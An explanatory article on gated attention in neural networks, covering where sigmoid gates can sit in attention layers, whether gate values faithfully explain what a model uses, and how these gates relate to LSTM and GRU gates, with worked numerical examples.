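# Gated attention and whether learned gates reliably explain what a model attends to

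## What are attention weights and gates, and what would make one a reliable reason?

Gated attention is a family of neural-network designs that add learned gates to attention, the operation by which a network combines information from different parts of its input. A gate multiplies a signal inside the attention layer by a number between 0 and 1, so the signal passes in full, in part or hardly at all. Attention is the core of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and is also used in networks that classify medical images or pick out evidence from documents. Anyone with access to the network can read its attention weights and gate values while it runs, and people often present these numbers as an account of what the network used. Whether that account is reliable depends a good deal on what one takes the numbers to mean.

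### Attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, set out the standard form of attention. Attention selects among items, which may be tokens (words or pieces of words), passages of text or patches of an image. The network turns each item into two vectors (lists of numbers), a key used for matching and a value that holds the content the item will pass on. The position that gathers the information has its own vector, the query. The network computes queries, keys and values by multiplying its internal state by matrices learned in training.

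To score an item, the layer takes the dot product of the query and the item's key. It multiplies the two vectors channel by channel (a channel is one entry in a vector) and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of channels in the key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next step with extremely small gradients, the signals a network learns from.

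That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all items

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

An invented model has to answer "When did the bridge open?" from three passages: one about the bridge's architect, one giving the opening date, and a ferry timetable. The keys have four channels, so √d is 2. If the dot products are 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The values have two channels, the first for information about people and the second for dates. They are (2, 0) for the architect, (0, 2) for the opening date and (1, 1) for the timetable. The output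 is (1.42, 0.58), so the layer mostly passes on information about the architect.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same three weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0, although the lower scores mean that every passage matches the query badly. The weights always sum to 100 per cent, even if none of the passages is useful.

A real layer also runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model used in much of the research on attention, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights for a single input.

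### Gates

The usual gate relies on the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88, and an input of −2 gives 0.12. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write the gate in a form that covers most designs:

y' = y × σ(xW)

Here y is the signal to be scaled, x is the vector that determines the gate, W is a learned matrix and y' is the scaled signal. In their models, x is the internal state of a token as it enters the attention layer. x and y need not describe the same thing, and engineers can put the gate at several points in the layer. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step, used the same multiplication long before transformers did.

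Unlike softmax weights, gate values don't have to sum to one, so all the gates in a layer can be nearly closed at once. Training usually doesn't specify what a gate should mean. It adjusts W and the network's other parameters to reduce prediction error, and the gate ends up at whatever value helped.

A scalar gate multiplies every channel of a signal by the same number, so it can only turn the signal down. For example, a gate value of 0.12 shrinks the bridge output from (1.42, 0.58) to (0.17, 0.07) and keeps the proportions the same. A per-channel gate has a separate value for each channel, so it can also change what the signal is about. Gate values of 0.1 and 0.9 turn the same output into (0.14, 0.52), which is now mostly about dates.

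Scalar gates leave far fewer values to interpret than per-channel gates. In the 15-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues tested, each attention layer has 32 heads with 128 channels each. A scalar gate on every head's output gives 32 values per token and layer, while a per-channel gate gives 4,096. The scalar version adds 1.6 million parameters and the per-channel version adds 201 million, yet they predict text almost equally well. Average perplexity, an error measure where lower is better, was 5.79 with scalar gates, 5.76 with per-channel gates and 6.03 with no gates. Averaging the 4,096 values would make them easier to read but could hide differences between them, since gates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two gates of 0.5.

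### Looking, counting and the reason for looking

People interpret attention weights and gate values in at least three ways. A high value might show that an item makes up a large share of what the model reads. It might show how much of what the model read contributes to the output. Or it might show which property of the item or the question produced the high value.

All three can differ in the bridge example. Suppose the layer has a per-item gate, which depends on both the query and the item and scales each passage's contribution before the layer adds them up. The effective weight is the attention weight multiplied by the gate value.

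| Passage | Attention weight | Gate value | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Opening date | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Ferry timetable | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The output is now (0.14, 0.45). The architect passage gets the most attention weight, but the date passage contributes most to the output. The table doesn't show why the gate on the date passage is open. It may be open because the passage contains a date, or because the passage is the shortest of the three and short passages were usually the right ones in training. The gate value would be 0.9 either way. The earlier per-channel gate also produced nearly this output, (0.14, 0.52), without distinguishing between passages.

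In any attention head, gated or not, a token's attention weight does not by itself determine how much the token contributes to the output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them and passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give an example from BERT. Many of its heads give very large weights to the separator, a token that only marks where one stretch of text ends. Earlier work had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, which is odd if weight means importance. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each token's vector after the value and output matrices had transformed it. For separators,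 a high weight tended to go with a short vector (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the product of the two was small and separators contributed very little to the output despite their large weights.

Effective weights have the same problem because they also leave out the length of the value vector. If the date passage had the value (0, 0.2) instead of (0, 2), its effective weight would still be 0.22, but its contribution would be a tenth as large.

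Gates can still add information that the attention weights lack. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) adds per-item gates to a model that picks supporting sentences from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that labels the sentences supporting each answer. Without gates, the model gave the supporting sentences slightly less attention on average (0.0129) than hard distractors (0.0136) and clearly less than random ones (0.0194). In the gated version, the gates clearly favoured the supporting sentences, with a mean value of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for hard distractors and 0.47 for random ones. The two versions were trained separately, so multiplying the gate values by the ungated attention weights would be rough at best.

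Explaining why a model attends to a particular token requires analysing what produced the attention score. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model supplies "Sally". An earlier analysis had correctly traced this to attention on the first "Sally", but that explains very little without knowing why that token received the attention. Kamath and colleagues broke the attention scores down into features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning. The relevant heads matched partly on any name and partly on names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, for matching only, the model stopped repeating "Sally"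 and predicted generic aunts' names.

Even this method explains only one score at a time, but a softmax weight also depends on every competing score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack ways to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Most later work uses this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a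 persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlighted words would have played no special part in the model's decisions. For the same reason, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A doctor's agreement with a heatmap shows only that the heatmap is plausible.

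The same caution applies to gates, even though a gate is part of the computation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. A gate value of 0.1 does cut the signal to a tenth, but "the model relied on the date passage" is a much stronger claim than "the layer multiplied this vector by 0.9" and needs its own evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about every model that its designers call inherently interpretable, with attention as their example.

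### Three requirements for a reliable reason

To be a reliable reason, a gate value should change when the real cause changes, predict what happens when someone alters the item or the gate, and stay the same across equally good training runs. A gate can meet each of these conditions to a different degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against labeling explanations as strictly faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

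If a gate is a reliable reason, it should change when its supposed cause changes. In the bridge example, if the date opens the gate, deleting the date should close it, and shortening the passage while keeping the date should make no difference. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite an Anthropic experiment as a model for this kind of check. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas explanation had been wrong, the swap should not have changed the answer this way.

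A useful manipulation has to distinguish the proposed cause from other possible causes. Šekrst and Geld describe several manipulations that shifted, in the expected direction, a measure of whether a model believes it is being tested. A state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would have shifted the same way. Deleting the whole date passage has the same weakness because it removes both the date and the short length.

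A reliable gate value should predict how the answer changes when the gate is changed. Here, closing the gate on the date passage should damage the answer far more than closing the one on the architect passage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. The second condition matters for gates. If a gate never fell below 0.3 in training and an experimenter forces it to 0, the model may break down simply because it was never trained in that state.

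Different ways of scoring such predictions can disagree. Two common tests measure how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the items that the explanation picks out, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those items, and a small drop is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

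The bridge example shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose the third passage also gives the opening date, and the architect passage helps confirm which bridge the question is about. Say the model's confidence is 0.9 with all three passages, 0.8 if either date passage is missing, 0.6 without the architect passage, 0.6 with one date passage alone and 0.2 with the architect passage alone. Deleting the architect passage lowers confidence by 0.3 and deleting one date passage lowers it by only 0.1, so the architect passage scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the architect passage lowers confidence by 0.7 and keeping only one date passage lowers it by 0.3, so the date passage scores higher on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because comprehensiveness measures what the model needed and sufficiency measures what would have been enough. Shanklin and colleagues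 conclude that anyone choosing a test has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used.

Stability across training runs matters because training involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines things such as the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests stability by training 200 text classifiers that differ only in their seed, keeping those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and comparing their explanations on the texts that all of them label alike. In an earlier study of the same kind, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), the 100 most accurate of 200 French classifiers scored between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance, so they can count as equally good.

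Other kinds of explanation often vary a lot between training runs. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), five networks per online course differed only in seed, but the importance they gave to each input feature varied widely. Rerunning the explanation method on a single network with new seeds changed the importance scores much less, so most of the variation came from the networks. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports an extreme case among vision transformers, which apply attention to image patches. Three seeds on the same data distribution produced one model with what the paper calls aligned explanations, one with inverted explanations and one with no usable explanations. These results are a good reason to test gates the same way, though they don't show how gates would do.

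Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers treat an explanation method as unfaithful if it explains two models differently when the models make the same decisions. Failing this test may not prove that a method is unfaithful, because models with the same outputs may reason differently. One network might learn to look for dates and another to prefer short passages, and both could do well on the same questions. Their gates would then differ, but each could be faithful to its own network, so a gate value that explains one network's decisions may not explain the other's.

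## Where can a sigmoid gate sit in an attention layer, and what does it change there?

Engineers have put sigmoid gates at every step of an attention layer, from the scores to the summed output, and "gated attention" can refer to any of these designs. How to interpret a gate depends heavily on where it sits. A value near 0 can mean that an item contributes almost nothing, that the item gets more attention than it otherwise would, or that a whole head contributes very little, whatever the items are.

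A score gate acts on the numbers that enter the softmax. Sigmoid attention replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each item. A value gate scales an item's value vector by a number that depends only on that item, while a per-item gate also depends on the query. An attention-output gate scales a head's output after the head has summed the items. Some models also add a learned "sink term" to the softmax denominator, which has exactly the same effect as a gate.

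In the bridge example, the three passages have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the gate is nearly closed for the architect passage (0.1) and nearly open for the other two (0.9). The ferry timetable's gate value was 0.1 earlier, but raising it to 0.9 makes changes in the passages' order easier to see. The table gives each passage's resulting weight. Wherever a gate acts after the softmax, this is the effective weight.

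| Placement | Architect | Opening date | Ferry timetable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| Scores multiplied by the gates | 0.261 | 0.525 | 0.214 | 1.00 |
| Logarithms of the gates added to the scores | 0.181 | 0.599 | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid attention with bias −log 3 | 0.711 | 0.475 | 0.250 | 1.44 |
| Value gates or per-item gates | 0.067 | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.37 |
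| Attention-output gate of 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| Sink term of 2.41 | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.50 |

A gate value of 0.1 gives the architect passage a weight of 0.261, 0.181 or 0.067, depending only on where the layer multiplies by the gate.

### Gates inside the score

In medical imaging, "gated attention" usually means the score gate that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced. In multiple instance learning, only whole sets of items (bags) have labels. A pathologist may record that a tissue slide contains cancer, for example, without marking which patches of the slide show it. The network turns each patch k into a vector hₖ and takes a weighted average of the patches. There is no query, so a patch's score depends only on the patch:

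score of patch k = wᵀ(tanh(V hₖ) ⊙ σ(U hₖ))

V and U are learned matrices, w is a learned list of coefficients, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The score is a sum over hidden channels, and each channel adds its coefficient times its tanh value times its gate value. A softmax over all the patches turns the scores into weights. Ilse and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 channels, so every patch has at least 64 gates.

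They added the gates because tanh is almost a straight line between −1 and 1 (tanh of 0.5 is 0.46), and they were concerned that this would limit the relations the network could learn. Multiplying by a sigmoid removes the near-linearity. To find the decisive patches, they proposed looking at the attention weights, which come out of the softmax, and not at the gates.

A closed gate sets one channel's contribution to the score to 0. A patch with a score of 0 still gets some attention weight, because the softmax takes exponentials and exp(0) is 1. If every gate on every patch closed, all the scores would be 0 and all the patches would get equal weight.

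Closing a gate can raise attention. Suppose the architect passage gets its score of 2 from two channels with fully open gates. The first has a coefficient of 4 and a tanh value of 0.75, so it adds 3. The second has a coefficient of −2 and a tanh value of 0.5, so it subtracts 1. Closing the second gate raises the score to 3 and the passage's weight from 0.665 to 0.844. Closing the first gate instead lowers the score to −1 and the weight to 0.090. With both gates closed, the passage still gets 0.212, the same as the ferry timetable. Determining whether a gate raises or lowers attention therefore requires the signs of the coefficient and the tanh value as well as the gate value.

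The same problem affects gates that multiply the whole score. In the table, the architect passage's score falls from 2 to 0.2 and the date passage's from 1 to 0.9, but the ferry timetable's gate has no effect because its score is 0. If the scores were −8, −9 and −10, the ungated weights would be the same as before, but fully closing the architect passage's gate would raise its score to 0 and its weight from 0.665 to more than 0.999. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a multiplicative gate pulls a score towards zero, so its effect depends on the score's sign.

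Gates on queries and keys, which Qiu and colleagues also tested, act on the scores too. A scalar gate on one item's key multiplies that item's score. A scalar gate on the query multiplies all the scores, which flattens the weights. A query gate of 0.1 gives the three passages weights of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and a fully closed one gives each a third, so the head attends to everything equally. Per-channel gates are harder to predict because they change which features of the query and key count towards the match. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) concludes that weakening queries or keys does not guarantee less attention to any particular token.

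There is a way to gate a score so that a closed gate does remove the item. Gu and colleagues needed one because they study which stored keys and values a language model can delete from memory during long texts. Their layer adds the logarithm of the gate to the score:

weight of item j = exp(score of j + log gⱼ) / sum of exp(score + log g) over all items

Adding log g to an item's score multiplies its softmax weight by its gate g, because exp(score + log g) equals g × exp(score), and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. As the gate approaches 0, log g goes to minus infinity, the item's weight approaches 0, and the other items' weights grow to make up the difference. In the table, the architect passage drops from first place to last.

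But rescaling makes the absolute size of these gates meaningless. Gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give the same weights as 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, and a uniform gate of any size leaves the weights unchanged. Gate values can't be compared across heads either, because each head has its own arbitrary scale.

This mattered in practice when Gu and colleagues trained such gates on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while keeping its other parameters fixed. Training on text prediction left the gates nearly constant, since the model had already learned to do well without them. When the researchers used the gates to choose which quarter of the stored tokens to keep, the model scored 4.33 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, compared with 70.01 with all tokens kept. The score rose to 44.86 after they fixed the gates of some always-kept tokens at 1 and made the gates of the remaining tokens share a limited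 total. The nearly constant gates were in a sense an accurate account of the model during training, because its attention had barely changed, but they were useless for ranking tokens.

### Sigmoid attention

In the designs so far, a softmax still makes the items compete. Sigmoid attention removes the competition. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, define it as

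weight of item j = σ(score of j + b)

where b is a bias, usually −log n for n items. With that bias, the weight equals exp(score) / (exp(score) + n). For the architect passage this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or 0.711.

The bias keeps the total weight from growing too large. Without it, a thousand items with a score of 0 would each get a weight of 0.5, for a total of 500. With it, each gets 1/1001, and the total stays just below 1. Ramapuram and colleagues suspect that sigmoid attention works because the bias keeps the output finite as the input grows. They also found that models with sigmoid attention train poorly if the attention outputs are too large early in training. With that problem solved, sigmoid attention matched softmax attention on language, vision and speech tasks.

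With softmax, deleting the architect passage raises the date passage's weight from 0.245 to 0.731, although neither the date passage nor the question has changed. Sigmoid attention with the same bias keeps the weight at 0.475. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which uses sigmoid attention in models trained on data from single biological cells, describes the weights as decoupled. Each weight depends on a single query–key product, so a query can attend strongly to several items at once.

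All the weights can also be low. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give sigmoid weights of about 0.0001 or less, while the softmax weights stay as they were. A low sigmoid weight can therefore indicate a poor match on its own, unlike a low softmax weight. Comparing sigmoid weights across inputs of different lengths still requires some care. If the bias depends on the number of items, an item with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.711 among three items but only 0.069 among a hundred.

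### Gates on an item's value

A value gate leaves the scores and the softmax weights alone and scales the value vectors:

output = sum over items of (attention weight of j × gⱼ × value of j)

With the gates from the table, the architect passage keeps its attention weight of 0.665, but its effective weight is 0.067. The other passages don't gain the weight it loses. Their effective weights also fall slightly, and the total drops to 0.37.

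Wang (2026) proves in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that this operation is equivalent to two simpler ones. The first rescales the effective weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.181, 0.599 and 0.220, the same weights as the logarithmic gate. The second multiplies the output by the sum of the weights before rescaling, 0.37. So value gates change both the relative weights of the items and the scale of the output. Wang connects this with two things plain softmax attention can't do: contribute nothing when no item is relevant, and weaken a value because of its content. Value gates can weaken a value directly, but they can make a head contribute nothing only by closing on every item the head attends to.

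What such a gate can select depends on its inputs. Wang compared a gate computed from the length of the value vector with one that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the vector's channels, giving σ(w · v + c), where w and c are learned. The values of the architect and date passages, (2, 0) and (0, 2), both have length 2, so the length-based version gives both passages the same gate. The channel-based version can separate them. For example, w = (−1.1, 1.1) and c = 0 give gates of 0.10 for the architect passage, 0.90 for the date passage and 0.50 for the ferry timetable.

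Neither version takes the query as an input. As *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* notes, a value gate applies the same factor to an item for every query that reads it. If the question changes to "Who designed the bridge?", the architect passage becomes the relevant one, but its gate is still 0.1. With an attention weight of 0.90, its effective weight would be only 0.09.

A value gate can still depend on the question indirectly if the question comes before the passages in a language model's prompt. Earlier layers may then have mixed information about the question into the passages' internal states, from which the gate is computed.

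Per-item gates take the query as a direct input. Yu and Ha use

gᵢⱼ = 0.05 + 0.95 × σ(f(qᵢ, kⱼ))

where f is a small learned network that takes query i and the key of item j. The gate can't fall below 0.05, so no item ever disappears completely. The layer does not rescale the effective weights afterwards. Yu and Ha point out that an earlier network for graph data, the Edge-augmented Graph Transformer, uses the same multiplication with gates for pairs of nodes.

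Value gates and scalar per-item gates have the same arithmetic effect, because multiplying a value by 0.1 and by its attention weight gives the same result in either order. They therefore share a row in the table, and both can reverse the order of items. Here, the architect passage falls from the largest effective weight to the smallest, below the ferry timetable. But a per-item gate can also change with the question, so it could be 0.1 for the question about the date and 0.9 for the question about the architect.

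Attention weights also affect how well training can adjust a per-item gate. Yu and Ha derive the training signal for each gate. The signal lowers the gate if passing on more of the item would increase the model's error, and raises it if that would reduce the error. Its strength is proportional to the item's attention weight, so, other things being equal, the signal for the ferry timetable's gate is less than a seventh as strong as the signal for the architect passage's (0.090 compared with 0.665). Yu and Ha start all gates close to 1, so an item that rarely gets attention might keep a high gate because the signal was too weak to lower it. However, the same small network computes every gate, so training on other items also affects this item's gate.

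### Gates on a head's output

The attention-output gate of Qiu and colleagues acts after the head has summed the items. For query token i, with internal state xᵢ, a gated head computes

output = σ(xᵢW) × sum over items of (attention weight of j × value of j)

If the gate is a single number, one can move it inside the sum, where it multiplies every item by the same factor. A gate of 0.2 gives effective weights of 0.133, 0.049 and 0.018, so the architect passage still counts 7.39 times as much as the ferry timetable. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used such gates in experiments on the starting values of a network's parameters. They write in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* that the gate does not change the softmax normalisation and only controls how strongly each head contributes.

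An output gate can turn a head off. Under softmax, a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere, often on a token with little content, called an attention sink. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), an output gate lets a head do roughly nothing without attending to a sink.

A closed output gate doesn't necessarily mean that the head found nothing relevant, because the gate is computed from xᵢ, the query token's state as it enters the layer, before the head has collected anything. Replacing the date passage with a recipe could change this layer's gate only if earlier layers had already carried information about the passages to the query token. In the first layer, the gate can't depend on the other passages.

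### Sink terms are gates too

Another way to let a head contribute less is to add a term to the softmax denominator. Wang traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned version, with a separate number b for each head:

weight of item j = exp(score of j) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(score) over all items)

Wang explains the extra term as a phantom item with score b and value zero, which takes some of the attention but adds nothing to the output.

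The formula contains no sigmoid, but Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that a sink term is equivalent to a sigmoid gate. Write Z for the sum of exp(score) over the real items and aⱼ for the ordinary softmax weight, exp(score of j) / Z. Then

exp(score of j) / (Z + exp(b))

= aⱼ × Z / (Z + exp(b))

= aⱼ × 1 / (1 + exp(b) / Z)

= aⱼ × 1 / (1 + exp(−(log Z − b)))

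= aⱼ × σ(log Z − b)

The first step multiplies and divides by Z, and the second divides the top and bottom of the fraction by Z. The third rewrites exp(b) / Z as exp(b − log Z), and the last applies the definition of the sigmoid. The result is the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by a gate that is the same for all items.

For the bridge passages, Z is 11.11 and log Z is 2.41. If b is also 2.41, the gate is σ(0) = 0.5, which halves every weight. Miller's version corresponds to b = 0 and gives a gate of 0.92.

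A sink term has the same effect on the items as a scalar output gate, but the sink gate depends on all the scores, while an output gate depends on the query token's state. The sink gate therefore recovers some of the information that softmax discards. If the scores drop to −8, −9 and −10, the sink gate falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

Low scores close the sink gate, but an open gate does not prove that the head found a good match, because Z is a sum and many poor matches can raise it as much as a few good ones. With b at 2.41, a thousand items that each score 0 give a Z of 1,000 and a gate of 0.99, while the three bridge passages give a gate of 0.5. Gollapudi and colleagues raise b with the logarithm of the number of documents, which counteracts this growth.

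Researchers tried sink terms in a small language model that has to find the right document among as many as 10,000 in its context. As the collection grew, irrelevant documents took up more and more of the attention. A sink term can't correct that, because it acts as a gate that scales the right document and all the wrong ones by the same factor. With 10,000 documents, the model put the right one first on 0.2 per cent of questions from MS MARCO, a search dataset. After training with a sink term, it did so on 2.5 per cent with the term switched off and 2.8 per cent with it switched on, so the gate itself had little effect by then. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents does change the ratios between documents, and it raised the figure to more than 16 per cent.

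### Which gates can distinguish items

Score gates, logarithmic gates, value gates and per-item gates have at least one gate value for each item, and sigmoid attention has a separate sigmoid for each, so all of them can treat two items in the same head differently. Scalar output gates, sink terms and scalar query gates have only one value for the whole head at each query, which can't be used to tell which item the head relied on.

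Computing an output gate from the head's summed output instead of the query token's state would not solve this. Yu and Ha give a counterexample. Suppose two items have attention weights of 0.5 each, and their values are a vector u and its opposite, −u. The weighted sum is zero, as it would be if the values were 2u and −2u. Per-item gates of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.4u in the first case and 0.8u in the second. A gate that receives only the sum gets zero both times, so it can't produce two different results.

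Output gates can still increase the relative weight of some items indirectly, because a layer has many heads. Suppose one head gives the three bridge passages weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Without gates, the architect and date passages each have a combined weight of 0.9. With gates of 0.1 on the first head and 0.9 on the second, the architect passage has 0.17 and the date passage 0.73. Adding weights across heads is crude, since every head has its own value matrix, but it shows that the layer's emphasis can shift from one passage to another while the ratios inside each head stay fixed. Interpreting the gates here therefore also requires knowing what each head attends to.

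Per-channel output gates offer a second indirect route. The earlier gates of 0.1 for people and 0.9 for dates shrink the architect passage's contribution from (1.33, 0) to (0.13, 0), but they shrink the date passage's contribution only from (0, 0.49) to (0, 0.44). The date passage now contributes most, although the attention weights haven't changed. But the date gate would also multiply the contribution of a passage with the wrong date by 0.9.

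Both routes depend on the gate acting while the heads are still separate. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate after the output matrix, which mixes the heads. Each channel then contains contributions from every head, so a gate on that channel can't turn down one head without affecting the others.

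## How do these gates relate to the gates of recurrent networks?

Gates came to attention layers from recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the sequence forward from step to step. Like attention, a gated recurrent network computes a weighted sum of its past inputs, and the gates supply the weights. Researchers have tried to interpret those gates for about as long as they have tried to interpret attention, and have run into some of the same problems.

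A simple recurrent network updates its summary, the hidden state h, with

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t (usually the vector for a word), W and U are learned matrices, and b is a learned vector. Training sends an error signal backwards through the same steps, and the signal usually shrinks at each one, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If every step halves the signal, about a millionth is left after 20 steps, so the network hardly learns from distant inputs.

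### The LSTM and its weighted sum

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory c that changes mainly by addition. In the version in common use, each of the first four lines has its own W, U and b:

candidate: c̃ₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

input gate: iₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

forget gate: fₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

output gate: oₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

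memory: cₜ = iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The original LSTM had only input and output gates. The input gate protects the memory from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate protects the rest of the network from currently irrelevant memory contents. Nothing could clear the memory, so Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate in 1999. Its name is a little misleading, because a value of 1 keeps the whole memory and a value of 0 erases it.

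Two of these gates have close relatives in attention layers. The input gate resembles a value gate, since it scales an item's content without any input from the later steps that will use it. The output gate resembles an attention-output gate, since it acts after the memory has combined the items. The forget gate works differently from any gate in the previous section, as unrolling the memory shows. Substituting the memory equation into itself gives

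c₃ = i₃c̃₃ + f₃i₂c̃₂ + f₃f₂i₁c̃₁

if the memory starts empty. In general, the candidate from step j survives at step t with the weight

iⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fₜ

This is its own input gate times every later forget gate. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, use this result to describe the LSTM memory as a "cousin" of self-attention. For a single channel with input gates of 1, four steps might look like this:

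| Step | Forget gate at this step | Weight at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (memory empty) | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 |

Step 3 has the lowest forget gate value but keeps a weight of 0.9. That gate halved what the memory held from steps 1 and 2 but did not affect what step 3 added. A heatmap that coloured each word by its forget gate value would therefore mark the wrong words.

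Later forget gates also can't increase step 1's contribution relative to step 2's. They multiply both by the same number, so the ratio of 0.405 to 0.45 stays the same until both are erased. An attention layer computes new weights for every query, so an item that gets almost no weight for one query can get most of the weight for the next. An LSTM can output old items selectively only if they are stored in different channels, which the output gate can scale separately.

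Levy and colleagues list three differences between LSTM weights and attention weights. An LSTM has a separate weight for each channel, while an attention head has one weight per item. LSTM weights can only shrink over time, which favours recent words. LSTM weights also don't have to sum to 1. In the table they sum to 2.755, and they would sum to 4 if the gates were fully open at all four steps.

### The GRU and its weighted average

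The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, is a simpler design without a separate memory. Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, write it as follows, leaving out the b terms:

update gate: zₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

reset gate: rₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

candidate: h̃ₜ = tanh(W(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + U xₜ)

hidden state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

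In a GRU, the update gate zₜ serves as both the input and forget gates, because writing more of the new candidate keeps less of the old state. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Some descriptions of the GRU swap zₜ and 1 − zₜ, so an update gate of 0.9 can mean that nearly all of the state is replaced or that nearly all of it is kept.

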